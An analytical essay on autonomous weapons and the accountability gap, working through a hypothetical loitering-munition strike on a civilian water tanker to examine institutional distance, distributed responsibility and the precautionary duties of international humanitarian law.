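# Autonomous weapons, institutional distance and the accountability gap

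## What does it mean for a weapon to choose its targets without human judgement?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without intervention by a human operator. People design the weapon, decide to use it and switch it on, but nobody then judges whether attacking the particular vehicle, building or person it is about to hit would be lawful and right. Campaigners and newspapers call such weapons killer robots, though few resemble robots and some are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. More than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026).

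Governments have argued about these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. In November 2026 the member states gave the group two more years but did not commit to binding rules, as AP reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Much of the argument is about whether an army that uses such weapons can obey international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The rest is about who is responsible when one of the weapons kills the wrong people. Both disputes depend on what people still decide in such an attack.

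The main definitions share the US Department of Defense's core idea of a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in promoting IHL, also explains how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, movement or radio signals. The weapon applies force when these measurements match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. On the ICRC's definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon because the person who lays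 it does not choose who steps on it.

The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group had dropped "identify" that May and then put it back. In September 2026 it adopted a final characterisation by consensus, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how to read it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It still covers a system when people set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within that category to attack. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified.

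Whether a weapon can select its own targets is a sensible test for deciding if it needs rules. But this does not reliably show who chose the target in a particular attack, because the same weapon may also have a mode in which a person selects targets.

### Drones, missiles and software that recommends

A remotely piloted drone may be thousands of kilometres from its pilot, who can still make every decision about targets and force. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch, but towards a target a person chose beforehand, so US policy classes it as semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Decision-support software proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. One example is Project Maven, an American programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Sari distinguishes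 such software from autonomous weapons by its physical effect, because at least one human decision separates its output from any use of force. How meaningful that decision is when the software produces targets quickly is a separate question.

Knowing that a weapon is a loitering munition does little to settle whether it chooses its targets without human judgement. Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until they dive on a target. A crew can launch one of them, the Israeli Harpy, without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar goes silent. Another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250, has a mode that matches camera images against learned features of target types, and its user sets whether it may attack a secondary target.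 *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's essay for the Lieber Institute, describes both weapons.

Military writers classify weapons by a person's part in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. When a human is in the loop, they must approve each attack. When a human is on the loop, they supervise and can stop an attack. When humans are out of the loop, no one does either. The Congressional Research Service points out that these categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is.

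The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is unclear. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. It classes the gun as out of the loop because the gun selects and engages targets on its own, even though its commander can switch it off. The entry adds that a person's ability to monitor and react falls far behind that of the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence. A supervisor with a clear picture and half a minute to act has real control, while one with a blip on a screen and two seconds has very little, yet both are "on the loop". In either case the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, so supervision gives a person the chance to judge a target without requiring anyone to do so.

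### A strike, step by step

When NATO forces plan an attack in advance, choosing a target takes many decisions, which Sari traces through the alliance's doctrine. The commander issues guidance on what to attack and why. Staff locate and describe candidates, check how good the intelligence is, review whether each candidate is a lawful military objective, and rank those that pass. Immediately before the attack, the crew must obtain positive identification, which means confirming that the object they are about to attack is the target the staff approved. Urgent targets go through a faster, less formal version of the same process.

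Three rules of IHL apply throughout. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

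Suppose a commander sends ten loitering munitions to spend three hours searching 24 square kilometres for vehicles that match a rocket-launcher profile. One of them destroys a water tanker and kills three civilians. Nobody saw the munition's image of the tanker before the strike.

| Step | What happens in the tanker case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The commander wants to stop rocket fire from the area | Commander |
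| Target profile | Engineers and officers choose the features of a launcher and fix how close a match must be | People, perhaps months earlier |
| Area and duration | The staff settle on 24 square kilometres and three hours | Commander and staff |
| Launch | The crew activates ten munitions | Commander and crew |
| Detection | A sensor picks up a long vehicle on a road | Machine |
| Selection | The classifier compares the image with the profile and accepts it | Machine |
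| Engagement | The munition dives and explodes | Machine |
| Damage assessment | Analysts study later images and find a burnt-out water tanker | People, afterwards |

People still make many judgements in this strike, but all those made before the explosion concern a category of vehicle, a stretch of land and a length of time. Nobody judges that this vehicle, on this road, is a launcher. Sari calls the missing element individuation. In his Lieber Institute essay, he gives the example of an army that has established that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives but still doesn't know whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. In the tanker case, a software match replaces the positive identification that the NATO process uses to determine this.

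Nobody judged whether destroying a launcher was worth three lives either, because nobody knew that the three people were there. The ICRC wants commanders to compensate by satisfying themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. Sari doubts that they can complete this check before activation, because there is not yet a particular object to check.

A rocket launcher is a simple case because it is a military objective by its nature, as are tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. After that, a classifier could identify the bus correctly and the strike would still hit a civilian object. In the tanker case, by contrast,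 the profile described a lawful target, and the machine wrongly matched something else to it.

### How likely was the mistake?

Suppose that in tests the classifier wrongly accepted 2 in 100 civilian trucks, and that fifty such trucks are in the search area. The expected number of false matches is 50 × 0.02, which is one. The chance that the classifier rejects all fifty is 0.98^50, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one false match. The chance of two or more is about 26%.

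These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the classifier assesses each truck only once. The second assumption would hold if every munition kept to its own 2.4 square kilometres and the trucks stayed where they were. If two munitions examined each truck, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would rise to 87%. Dependence between errors can instead lower that chance while making many false matches at once more likely. If the classifier fails only in a certain low evening light, and then fails for every truck, the expected number of false matches is still one, but it now comes from a 2% chance of fifty false matches, more than enough to use up all ten munitions. A commander who sees only the average error rate in a test report cannot tell which of these situations to expect. The rate may also be different on a road where the trucks, dust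 and shadows differ from those on the test range.

The error rate also doesn't determine what share of the matches will be wrong, because that depends on how many launchers are in the area. If the launchers drove off an hour before the munitions arrived, every match will be false, however good the classifier is.

Assuming the munitions attack whatever they accept, a commander who had these two numbers before launch could have worked out that a strike on at least one civilian truck was more likely than not, but not which truck would be struck or who would be near it.

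### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

People use the word "responsibility" for several things, which may not all fall on the same people in a case like this. People are causally responsible if their acts contributed to the deaths. That includes the commander who gave the order, the engineers who chose the threshold, and the dispatcher who sent the tanker down that road, even though the dispatcher did nothing wrong. Blame requires that somebody acted wrongly and without a good excuse, given what he or she knew or should have known.

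Legal liability depends on which body of law applies. Criminal liability for serious violations of IHL generally requires knowledge or intent, so a commander may deserve blame for carelessness without having committed a war crime. A state, however, can be liable for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Being accountable is different from being blameworthy, since a commander may have to account for their conduct and be found blameless, while someone else who deserves blame may never be questioned.

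This can create a responsibility gap, where a machine does serious wrong or harm and it would be unfair to blame any person for it. It can also create an accountability gap, where nobody has to explain a harm, face judgement for it or bear consequences, whether or not anybody is to blame. Discussions often treat the two as one. *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) reports a disagreement over whether autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap", but then deals largely with criminal liability. Some feared that programmers and commanders would lack the knowledge or intent needed for a conviction. Others replied that no gap could arise, because a person always decides to deploy the weapon. In the case of the water tanker, that reply identifies the commander as somebody to question, but it does not show that the commander did anything wrong or that any institution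 will question them.

### What is in use

The ICRC found in a paper first issued in October 2025 that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of these weapons are stationary, and an operator who can intervene watches almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the major exception. The ICRC also sees a recent trend towards looser limits on where armed forces use these weapons and what they target.

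There is much less evidence about weapons that roam and hunt for targets on land, like the ten in the invented case. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield but does not name a specific weapon or strike. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (Reuters) mentions alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In November 2026, AP reported activists' claim that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely. It is plausible that some such attacks have taken place, but nobody outside the armed forces concerned can say with confidence how many there were or how little human involvement they had.

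As A News noted that same month, public information does not always establish how far people took part in a given attack. The reasons are partly technical. Video of a drone's final dive looks the same whether a pilot steered it, a supervisor let it continue or nobody was watching. The difference may be one software setting on the same type of weapon. A manufacturer's brochure is evidence of what the weapon can do, but not of how a crew used it. Any records that would settle this belong to the unit that fired, and armies have ordinary reasons to keep them secret. An investigator who reached the burnt-out tanker could establish that a munition destroyed it, and probably which model, but would need the unit's data to find out whether anyone had looked at the image before the strike.

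## What is institutional distance, and what does autonomy add to it?

Everyone who made a decision in the tanker case was distant from the deaths, though not always geographically. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus separates four senses of distance in *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict*, a post for an ICRC blog. A drone operator thousands of miles from the target is geographically distant. Psychological distance concerns how people see what they are doing. Leveringhaus takes his example from a letter by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who contrasted a man who sets out to murder his aunt with the Nazis who built the death camps. She thought bureaucracy let many of those Nazis see themselves as people doing a job. Causal distance grows with the number of other people or machines that must act between someone's decision and the use of force, as in a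 military chain of command. Temporal distance is the delay between an action and the harm it causes, which for a landmine may be twenty years.

The four kinds of distance often do not occur together. Drone operators who report post-traumatic stress are far from the battlefield but psychologically close to it. In Rwanda in 1994, killers were physically close to the neighbours they hacked to death but thought of them as cockroaches. A general who watches his troops carry out his order is causally distant but may still feel close to what happens. The American nuclear deterrent depends on a complex chain of command, yet that chain can act within minutes.

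Institutional distance is a working term for the offices, decisions and time that separate the people who answer for a strike from the choice of its target. It combines causal and temporal distance and leaves out physical and emotional distance. The term is not established in writing about weapons, and researchers in international business already use it for differences between the institutions of two countries. A commander three kilometres from the tanker could be at a great institutional distance from the strike if what the weapon attacks depends on a threshold that a contractor set a year ago. A drone pilot on another continent who picks out the vehicle is at almost no institutional distance from the strike.

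Leveringhaus points out that IHL does not prohibit any kind of distance. If an attack complies with the rules, the number of people involved makes no legal difference. Long causal chains become a problem when something goes wrong. Investigators may be unable to find out who did what, or they may find out and conclude that no one did enough to be guilty.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. The tanker case has the same structure. If we invent some further details, seven people might have contributed to it as follows.

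| Person | Contribution | What that person can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Marked some blurred images of tanker trucks as launchers | The images were poor and a supervisor accepted the labels |
| Engineer | Set a loose match threshold so that few launchers would escape | The army asked for a weapon that finds launchers |
| Tester | Measured an error rate of 2 in 100 on a range in good light | The report stated the conditions |
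| Legal reviewer | Approved the weapon for areas with few civilian vehicles | Nobody asked about this road |
| Procurement officer | Bought the model that cannot send back images before it attacks | The budget did not cover the other one |
| Commander | Chose an area with fifty civilian trucks in it | Rockets were landing on a town, and the weapon had passed its review |
| Launch crew | Activated ten munitions | The order looked lawful and there was no image to check |

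Nobody listed in the table wanted to kill a civilian, and most of the excuses are partly true. The probabilities make them more persuasive. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of at least one false match among the fifty trucks was 64%. It would have been about 40% if the engineer had chosen a stricter threshold that halved the error rate, or if the commander had halved the search area, leaving twenty-five trucks in it. Both changes together would have reduced it to 22%. So the engineer and the commander can each say that a mistake might well have happened anyway.

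Thompson thinks people accept such excuses too readily. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds people morally responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. They need not be the main cause. A member of the launch crew might say that another crew would have launched the munitions if theirs had refused. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one crew, it works for every crew that could have taken its place, and then nobody is responsible for the launch.

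Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. The commander did not know about the tanker but should have known that such a mistake was likely. When officials claim they had no choice, Thompson takes them to mean they disliked the choices they had. The commander may have had to stop the rockets, but could still have searched a smaller area.

Under these tests, more people are responsible than the phrase "many hands" might suggest, and different people are responsible for different things. The commander answers for the area and the procurement officer for the missing image link. But Thompson concedes that in large organisational disasters, the harm can exceed the sum of what individuals can fairly be blamed for. He would appoint people in advance to find and repair faults in the organisation. Philosophers disagree about whether the unassigned remainder is a true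 responsibility gap.

### The last chance to reconsider

Most of these people would also have played a part if the army had sent a crewed aircraft. But the pilot would have looked at the vehicle before firing and might have noticed that it was a tanker, giving them a chance to catch mistakes made by the labeller, the engineer and the commander. Without that check, an early error can go uncorrected until the explosion.

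Pilots are a fallible check. Misidentification by people accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to research that Renic and Schwarz cite in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). The last person in the chain is also convenient to blame for everybody else's errors. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) uses the term "cooked apples" for people who suffer because others wrongly hold them to account. Still, a pilot who made a mistake could tell investigators what the vehicle looked like and why it seemed to be a launcher, while in the tanker case they have nobody to ask.

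Leveringhaus argues that the decision to kill is so grave that people should keep the opportunity to reconsider it, even when the target is lawful. This moral reason for keeping a person involved does not depend on how many mistakes that person would catch. He accepts that sparing the target is sometimes wrong, as when a hostage taker is threatening a small child.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, the philosopher Sigurd Hovd (2023) retells a story that shows why it can matter that a person has the chance not to shoot. In 2004 Paul Scharre, then a US Army Ranger, was with a sniper team watching Taliban routes near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six came along the trail with some goats, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. Scharre believes that the laws of war made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. The snipers didn't need anyone to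 have planned for this situation. Engineers could program a weapon to spare children, but they would have to think of such a case beforehand, and the sensors would have to be able to tell a child from an adult.

Leveringhaus's argument is more plausible if it concerns how much can change after the last human decision than if it requires that people be able to reconsider until the last moment. That requirement would rule out most weapons since the bow, because a gunner cannot call back a shell. But a shell lands soon after the gunner fires it, whereas the munitions in the tanker case search for three hours, during which the launchers can leave and a tanker can arrive. A button that aborts the search would help only if somebody could see what the munition was about to hit. On this reading, the argument is strong against weapons that roam unwatched for a long time, but weak against a Phalanx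 that a crew switches on when missiles are approaching.

Some of the decisions that determine who dies are made long before the launch. A classification error can enter during training, years before a strike, and by the time somebody dies it may be hard to connect the death with the original mistake. The magazine Responsible Statecraft credits the law professor Laurie Blank with the term "temporal accountability collapse" for this problem. "Collapse" seems too strong, because an army that keeps its training images, software versions and test reports can trace a bad label years later, although the labeller may have left by then. The more distinctive problem is that the same label affects every munition running that software, whereas a pilot who misjudges one tanker does not make other pilots misjudge theirs.

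### What systems do to the people who run them

Renic and Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, worry about what happens to an armed force once killing becomes a procedure. They accept that armies have always organised violence and that the rules of war are systematic too, but they are concerned about violence that puts classifying people and calculating how to eliminate them before everything else. Such violence treats each victim as a member of a category, and the victim has no way to show that he or she does not belong in it.

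Renic and Schwarz take their account of the killers from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman pointed to authorisation, routine and dehumanisation. People more readily condone violence that a legitimate authority orders or tacitly approves. Routine leaves fewer moments when anyone has to make a decision, and so fewer when a moral question can come up. And people who no longer see the victims as human feel less bound by moral rules. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three factors, with commanders deferring to a machine whose output looks neutral and superior, and designers, programmers and operators each attending to their own part of the work.

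The evidence for this is historical. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives, cleared out civilians and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded. Nazi camps sorted prisoners with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, the US defense secretary Robert McNamara ran the war by numbers, above all the body count, and American soldiers treated anyone in a conical hat as a potential enemy. The American drone programme at first targeted confirmed, high-level terrorists, but its standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to impose reforms. Renic and Schwarz claim only that the process is similar, and they say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

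The list of cases makes even this limited comparison look stronger than it is. Renic and Schwarz chose episodes that ended badly and did not examine as closely any procedure that restrains violence, such as the legal review of proposed targets, so it is hard to tell whether the system or its purpose caused the harm. Kitchener's army cleared the land because he wanted to deprive the guerrillas of support, and the Nazis built camps to destroy people. The Rwandan killers worked face to face. Kelman's mechanism is also an awkward fit, since he explained how people lose their inhibitions about killing, and when the munition struck the tanker there was no person whose inhibitions could have prevented the strike. Any loss of restraint must happen earlier, among those who choose the profiles, thresholds and search areas.

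The drone programme is the closest of the cases, but people chose the targets of those strikes, so they are poor evidence about autonomy itself. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge in a note that the dehumanisation was mainly at the level of policy, while many accounts of drone use describe intimacy and psychological strain. The programme does suggest that leaders who can kill easily and routinely may widen the category of people they are willing to kill. One could look for the same drift in an army with autonomous weapons by checking whether its target profiles broaden and its match thresholds loosen as a war goes on.

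### Does moral skill decay?

In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a related worry, which she called moral deskilling. She borrowed the idea from the sociology of work, where Harry Braverman had described how machines and managers took over workers' craft knowledge. Vallor argues that moral skill also needs practice. In her view, soldiers develop courage and discipline in war only through the experience of war, where mistakes have lasting consequences, and no classroom or simulator can replace that experience. If machines do the fighting, the people who supervise them may eventually have no wisdom to contribute. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, predicts something similar, because soldiers normally acquire military virtues through repetition on the job.

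Hovd doubts that only war can teach military virtue. If that were true, civilians would have no standard by which to judge their own army, and democratic control of the military would make little sense. Besides, the average soldier sees too little combat to form a habit. Hovd gives the example of Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam. In 1968, while US soldiers were murdering between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet, Thompson landed his helicopter between the troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a churchgoing family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and sees no reason why someone like him could not supervise autonomous weapons.

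One biography cannot establish where a person's courage came from. Hovd's reply also answers only part of the worry. Supervisors with excellent characters may still be bad at recognising a water tanker in a grainy image, or at noticing that a village looks wrong, if they have never had to do it. Hovd accepts that they may need new practical skills but does not think that lacking them would make people unable to tell right from wrong. That is true, but a supervisor who doesn't realise that the vehicle is a tanker won't know there is a moral question to consider.

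His own account of deskilling concerns the institution. A basketball player can lose an advantage when the league changes its rules, without becoming any weaker or slower. Similarly, officers can keep their character and training while new weapons change what their army can do. Autonomous weapons let an army multiply its attacks by buying more hardware, without finding a person to supervise each weapon. Suppose a hundred commanders each order one search a week like the one in the tanker case, and each accepts that a search will produce one false match on average. Only someone responsible for all the searches can see that the army should expect a hundred false matches a week.

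Hovd thinks something similar happened with American drones. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about the technology was contrary to the laws of war and that the United States had long used air strikes against enemy leaders. In Hovd's view, this reasoning hid the scale of the campaign, including what it was like for civilians to live constantly under armed aircraft. He therefore thinks leaders' moral judgement is more likely to deteriorate than operators'. He supports the argument with one historical example, and neither he nor Vallor measured anyone's judgement before and after a new weapon was introduced.

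### Older forms of distance

Some writers find all of this familiar. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, treats military AI as a continuation of artillery, strategic bombing and long-range missiles. It argues that if there is an accountability gap, institutions have created it by choice or negligence. In *Double Elevation* (2020), the international lawyer Ioannis Kalpouzos likewise sees autonomy as intensifying an old desire to rise above the enemy. Staff planning also spreads responsibility. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) cites an account with 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack. No single person makes the moral decision, but armies have had centuries to develop ways of keeping people responsible.

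Distance can also do some good. Being close did not stop the soldiers at My Lai, who could see that their victims were unarmed. According to NDU Press (2020), supporters of autonomous weapons stress that machines do not feel the anger, frustration and desire for revenge behind many war crimes. Distance can similarly reduce the effect of these emotions on people, since a planner who is not under fire can calm down, check the intelligence and ask a lawyer. With an autonomous weapon, however, the planner and the lawyer cannot deliberate about a tanker that they do not know is there.

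Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics struggle to explain why it should matter whether a person or an autonomous weapon kills a combatant. Institutional distance suggests part of an answer. However many stages a planned air strike goes through, somebody decides to attack a particular building. The people who answer for the strike may be far removed from that decision, but they can find the person who made it and ask for reasons. They can't do this in the tanker case, because nobody made such a decision.

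This differs in kind from a drone strike, though not from every older weapon. Nobody judges who steps on a landmine either, and gunners sometimes shell an area where they only suspect an enemy. These precedents are not very reassuring, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Mines also stay where soldiers put them, while loitering munitions can search a large area, and an army can use them for attacks that used to require a person to identify the target.

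*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but allow some with a human on the loop, under restrictive conditions. Having a human on the loop would restore the missing judgement only if that person could see each target and had time to think about it. DKI APCSS is right that armies can often choose to arrange this. In the tanker case, the procurement officer could have bought munitions that send back an image before they attack. But some armies want autonomous weapons because they keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and the jamming would block the image.

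## What must an armed force do before it attacks, besides getting the result right?

Many rules of international humanitarian law govern what people do before and during an attack, and an army has to follow them however the attack turns out. A commander who shells a house without trying to find out who is inside can break the law even if the attack kills only enemy soldiers. An attack that kills civilians can be lawful if the staff checked everything they could and were still wrong.

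Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. Some military powers, including the United States, have not ratified it, but most of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law. The last duty in the table, refusing manifestly unlawful orders, comes from general military law. The final column assumes a weapon like the munitions in the tanker case.

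| Duty | Who owes it | When | What could discharge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances (Article 36) | The state | During study, development, purchase or adoption | People, before launch |
| Make legal advisers available to commanders (Article 82) | The state | Whenever commanders need them | People, before launch |
| Instruct subordinates, and prevent and report breaches (Article 87) | Commanders | Before, during and after operations | People, largely before launch |
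| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm (Article 57) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Before the attack | People, before launch |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military (Article 57) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Before the attack | People for the category, perhaps a machine for the object |
| Refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm (Article 57) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | Before the attack | People, if they can foresee who will be near the target |
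| Presume civilian status in case of doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | Whoever identifies the target | At identification | Partly a machine |
| Cancel an attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive (Article 57) | The treaty names nobody | Until impact | Partly a machine, otherwise a person who is watching |
| Spare anyone who is surrendering or incapacitated (Article 41) | Whoever attacks | At the time of the attack | Seems to need human judgement |
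| Refuse a manifestly unlawful order | Every soldier | On receiving the order or carrying it out | Only a person |

The people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, must fulfil these duties, as the ICRC (2021) stressed in a position paper. A classifier's accuracy therefore matters as part of assessing their conduct. If the classifier could tell launchers from tankers better than a pilot can, relying on it might be the best feasible way to verify a target. Users could also meet part of the duty to cancel an attack through the munition itself, much as the Harpy breaks off when a radar stops transmitting.

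The rule on doubt is harder to program than it looks. Engineers can make the munition reject any vehicle that isn't a close match, but how doubtful a match is also depends on which vehicles are on the road. Suppose two launchers are in the search area and the classifier accepts nine in ten launchers. The commander should expect 1.8 correct matches and, from the fifty civilian trucks, one false match, so about 36% of the expected matches are wrong. With eight launchers in the area, the figure falls to 12%, even though the image of the tanker is the same. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so somebody has to choose a number and reset the threshold when the intelligence about launchers changes.

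People can carry out several duties entirely before launch, but only if they use what they learn from one in carrying out the others. In the tanker case, the legal reviewer approved the munition only for areas with few civilian vehicles, but this limit protected nobody because the staff never checked whether the road met it. A legal adviser at headquarters could have asked how many trucks used the road. The commander's duty to supervise covers people, not munitions, but the commander still had to make sure that the crew knew their obligations.

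Surrender is harder to plan for. A launcher's crew might climb out with their hands up while the munition is diving. The ICRC doubts that a target profile can capture such situations, because people surrender and react to wounds in many ways, and their legal status can change quickly.

### Refusing and refraining

The Israeli test for a manifestly unlawful order, quoted by the legal website Just Security, requires "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart", which a soldier should be able to recognise without a lawyer.

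The launch crew in the tanker case had nothing of this kind to refuse, because their order was to search for rocket launchers, not to hit a tanker. They could have refused if the order had been plainly criminal, for instance if the target profile had covered every vehicle on a road full of refugees. But nobody can refuse when only the image of the target would reveal the wrong and nobody sees that image. Bassok (2016) argued in *Missing in Action* that forces become more likely to carry out some manifestly unlawful orders when lawyers approve operations and soldiers no longer see the battlefield for themselves. If he is right, the legal advisers the treaty requires may make refusal less likely, because a crew can take a lawyer's approval as settling the matter.

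Soldiers may also hold back when an attack would be lawful, as Scharre's sniper team did with the girl and her goats. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey* that IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. They argue that an autonomous weapon systematically applies force to the full extent the law allows.

They describe holding back as a freedom, which is a weaker basis for a legal rule than a duty. Armies also expect soldiers to attack when ordered, and a soldier who spared every enemy would soon face a court martial. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that IHL only partly supports their position and look for more support in human rights law. The freedom to refrain also does little to protect the people near the tanker, because a pilot who recognised the vehicle would have had to break off the attack, whatever he or she felt.

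### Can a force bind its discretion in advance?

Critics of autonomous weapons mostly argue about results. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), their core objection is that the weapons will not reliably distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. Two international lawyers, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, wanted an objection that did not depend on the error rate. They found it in administrative law, which governs how officials use their power over individuals. In a talk to CCW experts, Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, set out the argument, which runs as follows:

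1. Most modern wars pit a state against armed groups in places where no accountable government protects civilians. The attacking state decides those civilians' fate, so it is exercising executive power over individuals.
2. Officials with such power must exercise discretion. They have to consider each decision in light of the purpose of the power and the rights and interests of the people it affects.
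3. Officials may not bind that discretion in advance, because each person deserves individual consideration and because nobody can foresee every complicated situation.
4. In war, this is how to understand the duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians. It lasts until the moment before somebody pulls the trigger.
5. An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people fixed beforehand, and it cannot reflect on its own reasoning. A force that launches one has therefore bound its discretion.

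Lieblich concludes that autonomous weapons must not make final targeting or killing decisions as long as they lack true discretion. The argument would not rule out a future system that had such discretion.

Lieblich expects defenders to reply that the programmers or the commander exercised discretion on the weapon's behalf. He thinks the programmers did so too early, and that the commander is unlikely to be able to predict what the weapon will do. If the commander could predict it exactly, he adds, the weapon would be too simple to comply with IHL. He exempts bullets and shells because they land so soon after being fired, but thinks landmines may be indiscriminate because they fix the decision in advance. A commander also knows that a mine can't exercise judgment and restricts its use accordingly, but may be tempted to leave the judgment to sophisticated software.

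The comparison between war and administration is the most vulnerable part of the argument. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that increasingly autonomous systems have been widely used in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where civilians on both sides have functioning governments. It is harder to describe an officer in that war as administering the people across the front line. The claim about predictability also fails in simple surroundings. A weapon that attacks warships far from any shipping lane can be both predictable and lawful, because there is little else for it to hit. Lieblich answers that such surroundings are uncommon in modern war and that even enemy troops may be surrendering. If the first answer is correct, it supports restricting most uses of these weapons, but not finding them unlawful in general.

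### Can a commander delegate the decision to a machine?

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, defended a ban that would hold however good the machines became. He starts from the premise that people have to interpret the rules of IHL and cannot apply them like a sorting procedure. For example, soldiers may attack a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities, but under ICRC guidance they must judge whether the person's act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether it is designed to help one side against the other.

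Asaro then argues that lawful killing requires somebody to consider the particular lives at stake, since otherwise the killing is arbitrary. He adds that officers can delegate authority to a subordinate only if the subordinate is a responsible human being, whom they must then oversee. He concludes that because a machine is not a responsible agent, nobody can delegate the authority to initiate lethal force to an automated process, even one that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. If a machine identifies targets better than people, Asaro would have it advise them.

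Asaro also appeals to due process, which he understands as a right to question a rule and how officials apply it. But an enemy soldier has no chance to question anything before a human pilot attacks either. Lieblich similarly objects that arguments from dignity and due process do not explain why these ideas apply in war. He offers the comparison with administration to fill that gap, so a defence of Asaro's argument that relies on this comparison also has the comparison's weaknesses.

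The premise about command does not depend on the comparison. An opponent can answer that a commander who launches a munition has delegated nothing, any more than a gunner delegates authority to a shell. This fits the ICRC's view that the duties stay with the users, and it seems legally right. But it is awkward for the commander in the tanker case, because someone who kept the authority to attack the tanker also kept the duty to verify it and cannot claim that the munition took over that duty.

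### Must anyone judge at the moment of attack?

Shany and Shereshevsky raise a difficulty for anyone who insists on human judgement. If programmers allow only lawful attacks, it isn't obvious how their decision differs morally from a soldier's on the battlefield. One difference is when they decide, but Article 57 of the treaty binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack" without expressly stating how long before the explosion they must do so. The law-of-war specialist Michael Schmitt, replying to a call by Human Rights Watch for a ban, argued that weapons that cannot meet the existing standards are already unlawful.

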